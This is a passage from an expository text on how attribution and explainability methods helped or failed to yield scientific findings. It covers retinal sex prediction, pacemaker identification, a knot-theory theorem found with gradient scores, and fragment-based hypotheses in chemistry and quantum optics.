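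Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of nine patches contains a signal, and in one X-ray all nine do. Covering any one patch changes nothing, so an occlusion map gives every patch a score of zero, while Shapley values give each patch 1/9. Neither map shows that any single patch would have been enough. The race signal was partly like this, since deleting one patch barely affected the predictions and many single patches were informative on their own.

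The planted cues complicate the pattern, because a definite position was evidently not enough for a cue to be found. A map could have marked a blurred background, but the methods did not do so reliably. Attention weights hardly picked out the words "the" and "a", although these are separate objects. It also seems to matter whether the cue is conspicuous, like a tag, and whether people can tell what the map has marked, as with the foxes' ears. If a map did highlight a blurred background, many viewers would probably think that the model relied on the scenery.

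These experiments don't show what happens with cues that cover the whole image, because both groups confined their cues to part of the image so that they would know the correct map. The average-brightness example shows that maps can fail on whole-image cues even when the method works perfectly, but nobody in either experiment had to look for such a cue.

People can find some diffuse cues by testing for them directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell a dataset's COVID-19 cases from its other X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely accessible collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Spanish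 archive BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues combined COVID-19 cases from BIMCV with X-rays from another archive to make their second dataset, and their models still learned shortcuts from it. A sharpness detector would not detect other kinds of difference, such as where patients' shoulders appear in the image.

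## Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Doctors have examined the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light, since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. Networks can do it from an ordinary colour photograph. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) call the task "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas. As with race in chest X-rays, doctors first learned from the accuracy of the predictions that the images contained a difference. Unlike with race, researchers then named possible differences, measured them in new photographs and taught them to people.

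### Maps of the optic disc

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, mainly to predict the risk of heart disease. The networks also predicted sex, with an AUROC of 0.97 on both test collections.

The group made the heat maps with separate, smaller networks that learn how much weight to give each part of the image, so the maps don't describe the networks that reached 0.97. Three ophthalmologists recorded what was highlighted in 100 maps for each prediction, without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, they agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of cases, blood vessels in 71 per cent and nonspecific features in 50 per cent.

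Every eye has an optic disc and vessels, so these maps don't tell an ophthalmologist what differs between men and women.

The published percentages also leave out the macula, the central part of the retina, although Korot and colleagues note that the ophthalmologists repeatedly reported seeing it highlighted. They have other evidence that its centre, the fovea, matters. Their network, which had an AUROC of 0.93, was less accurate when the fovea was diseased. On photographs from an eye hospital, it identified sex correctly in 85.4 per cent of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4 per cent of eyes with foveal disease. This difference is only suggestive, because diseased eyes may also differ from the training photographs in other ways.

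The networks can tell sex from a photograph of the retina. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) again reports AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for this task.

### An early attempt to teach what the maps marked

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues asked fellow ophthalmologists what the networks might be using. Their guesses included the distance between the optic disc and the fovea, the thickness of the choroid (a layer of blood vessels behind the retina), the geometry of the retinal vessels and traces of mascara.

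The group tested one genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the group rejected the explanation.

They then made occlusion maps of 120 photographs. The area around the optic disc strongly affected the network in 80 per cent of them, and the fovea, the centre of the macula, did so in about half. To find out what differed there, they drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions of the boxes largely overlapped between the sexes. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they noticed the angles at which vessels leave the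 disc and found that these correlated with sex.

They taught this sign in an online quiz, which 210 people completed. Participants read a tutorial, judged 50 photographs with immediate feedback, then judged 50 more without it. They averaged 54 per cent on the second set, only slightly better than chance, and ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants. The network's accuracy was 82.9 per cent.

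### Measurements from the clinic

Dieck and colleagues were responding to a study that had reached vessel angles without a heat map. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), whose paper has the same title, knew that networks could tell the sexes apart. They asked how far they could get with measurements that ophthalmologists already used, and took 39 of them from photographs of 112 healthy volunteers with an average age of 26. Seven described the shape and position of the disc and vessels. The other 32 described colour in eight small circles around the disc, including an index of redness calculated from the average red, green and blue values:

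$$\mathrm{TFI} = \frac{R}{R+G+B}$$

In the circle on the temporal side, for example, the averages were 139.5, 91.4 and 40.3 for men and 149.2, 105.6 and 51.9 for women. These give an index of 0.51 for men and 0.49 for women. Yamashita and colleagues explain that men have a thinner choroid, so its large red vessels show through more.

Of the 39 measurements, 25 differed between the sexes at the 5 per cent level. The group did not correct for the number of tests, which later researchers criticised. If none of the 39 were related to sex, about two would still be expected to reach that level by chance, though they would tend to do so together because many of them overlap. A strict correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by 39, would leave ten differences, all in colour. The criticism therefore weakens the findings on vessel angles more than those on colour.

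A formula combining seven of the measurements had an AUROC of 0.779, which the paper's abstract calls an accuracy rate of 77.9 per cent. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) reports 80.4 per cent for a similar method and concludes that the known measurements are insufficient, because AI had reached 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is evidently Poplin and colleagues' AUROC, so comparing it with accuracy is only rough, but the networks were clearly using information beyond the known measurements.

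### From pictures to 14 hypotheses

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues developed a procedure for going from a neural network to a tested claim about the retina. Its four phases are CNN development, inspiration, exploration and verification. Each round of measurement uses photographs not used in any earlier phase.

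In the first phase, the group trained a network on part of a set of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on illnesses that are more common in one sex. They also flipped every photograph of a right eye to look like a left eye, to remove a large difference unrelated to sex. The network's AUROC was 0.728 on test photographs from Vancouver and 0.658 on those from a public collection. Both scores are far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues, but they had about 540 times as many training images.

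In the inspiration phase, the group looked at two kinds of picture, the first of which was Guided Grad-CAM. This method multiplies a coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer pixel map made with guided backpropagation, which the glaucoma researchers had dropped after one of their tests. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea in both men and women. They added little to what Poplin and colleagues had published six years earlier.

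The second kind of picture came from feature visualisation, which is not an attribution method. The software starts with a photograph or random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges and more contrast. In the "female" versions, the discs faded. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), also describes a dark ring around the disc in the "male" pictures.

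These pictures suggested what might differ and in which direction, which the heat maps could not do. The researchers still had to interpret them, and had chosen the software settings that gave the most interpretable results. They settled on two themes, that men have more prominent vessels and more prominent optic discs, and turned these into 14 measurable hypotheses:

- Men's optic discs are larger, brighter and sharper at the edge, and the area around them is darker (four hypotheses).
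- Vessels cover more of a man's retina as a whole, more of each of its four quarters and more of the macula (six hypotheses).
- The zone without vessels at the fovea is larger in women.
- Men's vessels have more nodes, more branches and a greater total length (three hypotheses). To count these, software traced the vessels and reduced them to a network of thin lines, in which nodes are the points where lines meet or end.

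### Two rounds of measurement

The group tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs, then used 400 more to retest the nine it counted as successful. The table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Feature | 100 images | 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
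| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper temporal quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Area of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower temporal quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Size of the zone without vessels | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

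Every effect shrank. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, an effect size of $d$ means that a randomly chosen man has a higher value than a randomly chosen woman with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For vessel nodes, the probability was about 76 per cent in the first round and 58 per cent in the second. An ophthalmologist who counted every node in a photograph would still be wrong about sex almost as often as right.

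The first round exaggerated the effects because it was small. With about 50 photographs of each sex, a difference needed an effect size of roughly 0.33 to pass. All five confirmed effects were below 0.33 in the second round, so if those later figures are about right, each effect passed the first round partly by chance. Delavari and colleagues had expected false positives from the small set, so they made the second set four times as large. If they had stopped after the first round, they would have reported four differences that the second round did not confirm, and much larger effects for the other five.

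The verification is weaker than it appears in the table. The reported P values match one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Using them is defensible because the group had stated the direction beforehand, but by a rough calculation only three of the five features would pass the usual two-sided test after the same correction. Total vessel length and coverage of the upper temporal quarter would fail. The paper's own results for the first round also show ten features with a P value below 0.05, not nine, and the second round leaves out the tenth, vessel coverage of the macula.

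### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the features. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and chose the man's. They did 100 trials without feedback, trained for about 15 minutes, and then did another 100 trials without feedback. During training, they saw a short illustrated presentation of the features and then practiced on 50 pairs, seeing the correct answer after each choice.

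| | Before training | Practice with feedback | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Afterwards, both were right about two-thirds of the time on trials that showed no maps and no advice from a network. The training had therefore taught the ophthalmologists a skill they did not have before.

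The experts' years of practice did not help them learn, and the novices did better during training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where finding the rule was harder than applying it. Both groups did worse once the feedback stopped.

They also report that people performed on par with the network. The comparison is fair because people chose the man from a pair of photographs, and an AUROC is the chance of ranking such a pair correctly. The network's AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.658 therefore correspond to 73 and 66 per cent of pairs. But this network was weak compared with Poplin and colleagues', which would get about 97 per cent of pairs right, so people still could not use most of the information about sex in the photographs.

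The experiment lacked a comparison group that practised on the 50 pairs with feedback but was not told about the features. People can learn a visual category from feedback alone, so nobody knows how much of the 14-point gain came from the named features.

Some rough arithmetic suggests that feedback may have taught people something extra. If the five confirmed features were independent of one another, their effects would combine to

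$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.27^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.19^2} \approx 0.55,$$

and someone who used all five perfectly would choose correctly in about 65 per cent of pairs. The features are unlikely to be independent, because vessels with more branches also tend to have more nodes and greater length, so the true limit is probably lower. Yet ordinary people who judged by eye averaged 66 per cent. They may have picked up other differences from the practice pairs, or noticed more about the vessels than the software measured, or the test pairs may have been easier than the photographs in the second round.

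Dieck and colleagues' quiz, however, makes it more likely that Delavari and colleagues' features helped. Its participants also had feedback on 50 photographs, along with a different rule, but reached only 54 per cent, so feedback on that many images evidently doesn't guarantee much learning. Judging one photograph is harder than choosing between two, but that accounts for only part of the gap. The two studies also used different photographs and participants, so the comparison can't replace the missing group.

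### How new the features were

Delavari and colleagues call their study the first to derive specific sex differences in retinal photographs solely from deep learning and to try to teach them to ophthalmologists. Dieck and colleagues arguably did both three years earlier. They wrote that occlusion maps had drawn their attention to the vessels, and 30 ophthalmologists took their quiz. Dieck and colleagues' result was much weaker, and they had no separate round of verification.

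Yamashita and colleagues had already reported one of the five confirmed features. They found that men had lower green and blue values around the disc, and that the circle on its temporal side was darker because its red value was lower too. Nobody seems to have reported the other four as sex differences before, but they are familiar measurements. Poplin and colleagues mention earlier research linking the width, branching and twisting of retinal vessels to heart health. The new information was that some of these measurements differ slightly between men and women.

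Even this was close to what ophthalmologists had suggested. The guesses Dieck and colleagues collected included the geometry of the vessels, but only as a vague entry in a long list, and nobody had said that men would have more branches. An ophthalmologist could therefore have named the right structure, which the heat maps also highlighted, but not the particular difference between men and women.

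People also did much of the work that the study credits to AI. The idea that men have more vessel branches came from researchers, who looked at tubes in a distorted photograph, thought of vessels and chose features that software could count. Delavari and colleagues call this phase "inherently subjective" and add that other groups might have found other themes. They did not identify the macula as a theme, although earlier studies had pointed to it. They defend the subjectivity as a normal part of science, where hypotheses may come from anywhere as long as the tests are strict. This is a good defence of the five findings, but it makes it harder to say how much the explanations contributed. A group that had tested every vessel measurement in the textbooks might have found the same differences.

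Yamashita and colleagues came close to doing that. Their formula had a higher AUROC than Delavari and colleagues' network, without using any picture from inside a network. The comparison favors the formula, because they tested it on the same small group of young volunteers they had used to choose its measurements. But it shows that researchers could make considerable progress with clinical knowledge alone once they knew from a network's success that the difference existed.

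It is also unknown whether the network used the confirmed features. Delavari and colleagues raise this doubt about Yamashita and colleagues' measurements, but it applies equally to their own. They could have tested it by, for instance, brightening the ring around the disc and checking whether the network's score moved towards "female". Even if the network didn't use the five features, they are still evidence of how male and female eyes differ.

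Their biological meaning is less clear. In Yamashita and colleagues' sample, men's eyes were on average 25.7 millimetres long and women's 24.8. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* found that, among both men and women, people whose retinas looked more masculine tended to have longer eyes. Some of the differences between male and female retinas may therefore come from the size or shape of the eye.

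### Diabetic eyes

The same group later applied the first half of the method to diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained two networks to tell men from women among patients with the disease. They used 2,967 photographs and matched the sexes for age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and long-term blood sugar. The networks had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

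Guided Grad-CAM maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women might be at higher risk of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and men of proliferative retinopathy, in which abnormal new vessels grow. But they did not measure lesions to test this, and they acknowledge that the specific features "remain unclear". They also did not test whether doctors could learn anything from the maps.

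The split in the newer maps could have a simpler explanation, either ordinary differences between the sexes or the way a particular network divides up the task. The 2023 paper describes an earlier study, with a different kind of network, in which the macula gave the most evidence for women and the optic disc for men. That study covered retinal photographs in general, not diabetic disease. The group's own maps of healthy eyes had not shown the split, but Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that they had no healthy photographs from the same source as the diabetic ones.

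### Two pacemakers

A heat map is more useful when the reader can see why the detail it marks matters. Howard, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise pacemakers and similar implants on chest X-rays. Hospital staff need to know who made a device before they can communicate with it, because each manufacturer uses its own equipment. The network correctly identified the manufacturer in 99.6 per cent of 225 test images. Five cardiologists who used a published flow chart had a median score of 72.0 per cent.

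Two of the devices, the Medtronic Advisa and the AT500, look almost the same on an X-ray. Readers of the paper see one Advisa and have to find the other Advisa among three unlabelled images. They then see gradient-based saliency maps of the AT500, which are bright around a small circuit-board component that the Advisa lacks. Once readers know this, they can check for themselves whether the component is present.

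This map had the same advantage as the chick sexer's circles. The component's presence alone settled the question, so nobody had to work out whether its size, colour or texture mattered. A cardiologist who learned of the component from the map would have learned a fact about the device itself. The engineers who designed the AT500 presumably knew about the component already, but it was new to the people who read the X-rays.

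Howard and colleagues write that people find the distinction straightforward once they have seen the component, but did not measure this. They demonstrate it with one pair of devices, out of 45 groups of models, and their main text doesn't show how many of the other maps mark anything as clear. They had baseline scores for five cardiologists and a map for every group of models, so they could have taught the cardiologists from the maps and retested them on new X-rays.

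## A theorem about knots that began with attribution scores

Delavari and colleagues found small differences between men's and women's retinas, and new photographs could still overturn some of them. In pure mathematics, a proof can rule out that kind of reversal. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used attribution scores to help them find a relationship between two kinds of measurement of a knot, and then proved it. The group included mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

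### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the string. This can be hard to tell by eye, so mathematicians calculate invariants, quantities that are equal for any two versions of the same knot.

One invariant is the signature, an even whole number that can be positive, negative or zero. Mathematicians can calculate it from a surface whose edge is the knot. The signature limits how simple such a surface can be in four-dimensional space.

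Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the space that remains when the knot is removed has a natural hyperbolic geometry, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares to a saddle surface with an extra dimension. This space has a definite volume. It also contains a tube around the missing knot, widened until it touches itself. Cutting open the tube's surface and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. One side, of length $\lambda$, runs along the knot, and the other, $\mu$, goes once around the tube. If the first side is horizontal, $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ is how far the second leans sideways and $\mathrm{Im}(\mu)$ is how high it rises.

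The signature and the hyperbolic measurements belong to different branches of mathematics, and nobody had found a connection between them. Davies and colleagues suspected there was one.

### Gradients averaged over many knots

The group chose about a dozen geometric quantities and used specialist software to calculate them and the signature for large collections of knots. They then trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right for 78 per cent of knots outside its training data, compared with 25 per cent by chance. No prediction was off by more than 2, which is the smallest possible error because signatures are always even.

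To find out which quantities the network relied on, the group calculated a gradient score for each input $x_i$ and averaged it over the whole collection $\mathcal{X}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling out. If a small increase in an input changes the loss at a rate of +2 for one knot and −2 for another, the plain average is 0 but the score is 2. These averages describe the network's behaviour over a whole collection, so they are more useful to somebody looking for a general law than a saliency map, which describes one image.

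Three inputs stood out: $\lambda$, $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ and $\mathrm{Im}(\mu)$. They already had names, so nobody had to interpret a highlighted region. The group trained a second network on these three alone, and it did as well as the first. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that an attribution map may not be a true explanation and needs validation. The second network's accuracy provided much of that validation here, because it would have shown that these three quantities are almost as useful as the full list for predicting the signature even if the scores had misrepresented the first network.

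### The natural slope

The scores did not show how the three quantities combine. The mathematicians worked out the combination by thinking about the parallelogram. They defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles, and is zero for a rectangle. If an ant starts on a loop around the tube and walks off at right angles to the loop, it will have travelled once along the knot and drifted some way around the tube by the time it gets back to the loop. The slope is this drift measured in turns, and need not be a whole number.

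Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, the companion paper that contains the proof, give these two examples:

| Knot | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −8 |

The signature is roughly half the slope. For a knot with slope 1.83, half the slope is 0.91, and the nearest even number is 0, the correct signature. A slope of −18.61 gives about −9.3, which rounds to −10, one even number away from the true value of −8. A linear model that used only the slope was 78 per cent accurate on the group's data, so a short formula did as well as the original network.

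### A false conjecture and its repair

The group first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, $\sigma(K)$, is never much larger than the volume:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that work for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The group generated about 36,000 knots from braids of a special form in order to break the conjecture, and some of them did.

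The companion paper proves the failure with a simpler family, made by adding $q$ full twists to three strands that run side by side in the same direction in a suitable knot. For large $q$, the slope is about $-9q$ and twice the signature is about $-8q$. The gap between them is therefore about $q$, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants makes the bound hold for every knot in the family.

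The theorem that the group eventually proved adds another geometric quantity. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}.$$

The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. It is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits around every point outside the tube without overlapping itself. Halving it makes the permitted gap eight times larger. In the twisted knots, the radius must shrink as the twists accumulate, because the gap grows and the volume does not. The theorem does not give the value of $c$, but the group knows from its data that $c$ must be at least about 0.234 and conjectures that 0.3 is enough.

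The proof also explains why the slope appears. The mathematicians construct a surface bounded by the knot, with an edge that runs around the tube $n$ times, where $n$ is the even number closest to the slope. Gordon and Litherland's 1978 theorem gives the signature as $n/2$ plus a correction calculated from the surface. The correction is small if the surface is simple, and the mathematicians show that they can always build a surface whose complexity is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius.

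### What the scores contributed

| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| The suspicion that geometry and signature are related | Mathematicians |
| Evidence that they are | The network's accuracy |
| Three relevant quantities out of about a dozen | Attribution scores |
| The formula for the slope | Mathematicians |
| Counterexamples | Mathematicians, with specialist software |
| The corrected bound and its proof | Mathematicians |

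Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, proposes a similar division of labour, in which interpretability methods identify which data a model used and experts work out why. The knot result also required an account of *how* the quantities combine. Mengaldo considers this just as important but notes that it is often unavailable.

The scores may have contributed slightly more than the table suggests. Davies and colleagues report that the injectivity radius was among the next most important inputs after the first three. They do not say whether its score or studying the counterexamples led them to the corrected bound.

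### What a proof settles

Anyone with the right training can check the proof without the network, so its validity doesn't depend on whether the gradients described the network faithfully. User studies leave more room for doubt. In the retina study, practice with feedback may explain some of the ophthalmologists' improvement. That improvement was also an average, whereas the theorem covers every hyperbolic knot.

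Testing the first conjecture on more data would probably not have shown that it was false. It had already survived several large datasets, and ordinary held-out knots would probably have supported it too, because exceptions are rare unless somebody deliberately constructs them. The group also guessed early on that the signature and $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ always have the same sign when the signature is large relative to the square root of the volume. That guess looked right on a plot but was also false.

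Novelty is easier to judge in mathematics than in radiology, although a proof establishes only that a statement is true, not that it is new. A chick sexer may know far more than he has ever put into words, but a mathematician who had only sensed a link between signature and geometry would not have had this theorem, because the theorem consists of an exact statement and its proof. Mathematicians also publish their results, so others can search for earlier versions. Davies and colleagues found quantities in the literature that resemble the natural slope, but nothing that connected hyperbolic geometry to the signature.

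The proof can't show whether the group needed attribution to find the theorem. Testing that would require a second team of equally good mathematicians working on the same data without the network.

### Davis's objection

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that the network's role was small. He says he knows very little about knot theory, and he does not question the theorem's value. He divides the project into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, the discovery that the signature is predictable and the reduction to three inputs. Neural networks are most useful when there are many low-level inputs, such as pixels, and the answer depends on them in a complicated way. The knot problem had millions of examples, a simple formula and about a dozen inputs, three of which were relevant. Davis thinks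 conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

The companion paper unintentionally supports him. It reports that the group's initial scatter plots compared the signature and several related invariants with a handful of geometric ones. The strongest and most surprising correlation, it says, was between the signature and $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$. Elsewhere, it credits machine learning with revealing this relationship. It is unclear how much the mathematicians had already seen in the plots when they calculated the gradients. If the plots came first, the scores may mainly have led them to consider $\lambda$ and $\mathrm{Im}(\mu)$ as well.

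Davis also rejects the claim that the network guided anybody's intuition. He argues that people grasp a concept intuitively by connecting it to something familiar, and that no teacher would try to give students that grasp by reporting that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of millions of examples. He grants that the network gave the mathematicians advice about which features seemed important, and that this is "not to be sneezed at". *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) uses "intuition" more broadly. It argues that deep learning is most helpful with the intuitive parts of mathematics, which it says include spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie. On that definition, picking out three quantities counts as help with intuition, so this part of the dispute is largely about what "intuition" means.

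The argument about statistics is more serious, but it concerns the deep network more than attribution. Davies and colleagues describe gradient scores as broadly similar to sensitivity analysis in classical statistics. If a simpler model had ranked the same inputs, the mathematicians would still have started from scores for named quantities.

Davis is more impressed by the group's second result, which concerns permutations, the ways of rearranging a list of objects. Mathematicians define a polynomial and a graph for certain pairs of permutations, and a conjecture then 40 years old holds that the graph determines the polynomial. The graphs can have 362,880 nodes, too many to examine by eye. Gradient scores highlighted parts of the graphs where one type of edge, called an extremal reflection, was unusually common, although the network was not given labels for the edge types. The mathematicians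 had not expected this, and when they investigated, they found a way to split each graph into two parts and a formula that computes the polynomial from those parts.

Davis agrees that the scores gave the mathematicians information they had not anticipated, and that his point about conventional statistics does not apply here. The theorem does not prove the full conjecture. A graph can have many such splits, and the group proved only that a particular one works, without a way to identify it from the unlabelled graph.

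He also warned that the method might be a one-off. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes at least one later study that followed the same approach. It examined objects called affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties and led to a new rigorous result.

### The same knots with a smaller network

In *KAN*, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the knot analysis with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which each connection is an adjustable curve that a person can plot and inspect. Their network predicted the signature with 81.6 per cent accuracy using about 200 adjustable numbers, while the original network used about 300,000. They add that another group later reached 80 per cent using an ordinary network with 60 adjustable numbers, though that result is unpublished. *CVKAN* (2025) reports 83.5 per cent for a Kolmogorov–Arnold network with 527.

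These results support Davis's view that the problem did not need a large network. But everyone who obtained them already knew there was something to find. Davis did not try a conventional method on the data.

Liu and colleagues also used software to turn their networks into formulas. The table compares three of these formulas with the mathematicians' slope. The last column shows how closely each one tracks the slope, where 1 is a perfect match.

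| Formula | Accuracy | Match with the slope ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, found by mathematicians | 83.1% | 1 |
| Automatic, small network | 62.6% | 0.897 |
| Automatic, larger network | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| Automatic, told to look for a ratio | 82.8% | 0.997 |

The formula from the larger network is practically the same function as the slope, but it is written in nested exponentials, sines and tangents that nobody would connect with a parallelogram. The software produced something recognisably similar to the slope only after the researchers told it to assume that the formula was one polynomial divided by another. So even when a machine supplies the "how", people may still have to find a form of it that they can understand.

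The two analyses found the same three inputs important but ranked them differently. According to Liu and colleagues, $\mathrm{Im}(\mu)$ ranked first in the original scores, whereas their own network relied mostly on $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$. Used alone, $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ gave 65.0 per cent accuracy and $\mathrm{Im}(\mu)$ gave 43.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that subtle choices in the algorithms may explain the difference in ranking.

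The formula for the slope suggests another possible reason. At $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 1 + i$, the slope is 10 × 1/2 = 5. Its derivative at that point is 0 with respect to $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ and −5 with respect to $\mathrm{Im}(\mu)$. A gradient-based score for $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ would therefore be 0, even though the sign of $\mathrm{Re}(\mu)$ determines the sign of the slope. A mathematician who kept only the top-scoring input could have discarded the most informative one.

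Liu and colleagues then let their method search for any relationship among the invariants, without choosing the signature as the target. It found three, all already known. They acknowledge that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

### One method in chemistry and quantum optics

The knot project succeeded partly because there was something left to find in the area it studied. Friederich, Krenn and colleagues (2020) applied one method to two sciences in *Scientific intuition inspired by machine learning generated hypotheses*, which makes it easier to see how much the results depend on the subject.

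Their method treats both molecules and optical experiments as graphs. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the connections are chemical bonds. In an experiment, the nodes are devices such as crystals and detectors, and the connections are the paths of photons. Software lists the fragments in each graph, then trains a series of small decision trees to predict a property of the whole molecule or experiment. Each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fragments that contribute most to the predictions become hypotheses of the form "this fragment raises (or lowers) the property". Like the averaged gradients, these scores describe a whole dataset, and the fragments are concrete enough for a specialist to recognise.

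In chemistry, the method mostly recovered what chemists already knew. It found that carbonyl groups make molecules more soluble in water and that certain carbon chains make them less so. It also identified nine groups of atoms that affect the energy of a molecule's outermost electrons, five of which were easy to find in textbooks or on Wikipedia.

In quantum optics, the task was to predict how strongly an experiment would entangle three photons, that is, link their states in a way that has no everyday counterpart. The measure was

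$$n_Q = \log_2(d_1 d_2 d_3),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of dimensions in which photon $i$ is entangled with the others. Three dimensions each give $\log_2 27 \approx 4.8$, and six each give $\log_2 216 \approx 7.8$.

The two fragments that lowered this measure most were central to the two experiments that had produced this type of entanglement in the laboratory. In one of these fragments, photons from two crystals meet directly at a beam splitter. Both crystals produce photons in the same three modes, and adding more is difficult once these have mixed. Several of the most helpful fragments shift the modes by three, turning modes 0, 1 and 2 into 3, 4 and 5, so a physicist can get six modes by shifting one set before the photons meet. Friederich and colleagues say that such rules were "not known or postulated before" and contradicted some of the field's current understanding.

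Prior experience probably explains the contrast better than data quality does, because the group could calculate the relevant properties in both fields. Chemists have long collected rules of thumb about solubility and electron energies, and the group chose these properties to see whether the method would recover those rules. Physicists had far fewer successful experiments to learn from, and quantum effects are counterintuitive. They had also designed their experiments partly for convenience. Sending one of a crystal's outputs straight to a detector makes the initial state simpler to handle, but it limits that photon to three dimensions.

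The chemistry results support this explanation. When the group studied properties for which chemists have fewer rules, such as an energy gap that matters in the molecules used for some displays, the method found less familiar fragments alongside the expected ones. Whether attribution finds something new seems to depend on how thoroughly people have already explored the particular question, which varies within a science as well as between sciences.

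The claim of novelty is weaker for the quantum optics result than for the knot result. Nobody asked physicists beforehand what they expected, and the group left systematic testing of the hypotheses to future work. An expert interpreted the list and could explain the main rules afterwards with fairly short arguments. For example, a photon with only three available modes obviously can't be entangled in six dimensions, so a physicist might have said so if asked the right question.

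Knot theory, by contrast, was well explored, and Davies and colleagues were surprised that such a simple connection had gone unnoticed. But researchers who studied signatures and those who studied hyperbolic geometry had mostly asked different questions. The network happened to use both, taking hyperbolic invariants as inputs and predicting the signature.

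## Judges' detention decisions and defendants' photographs

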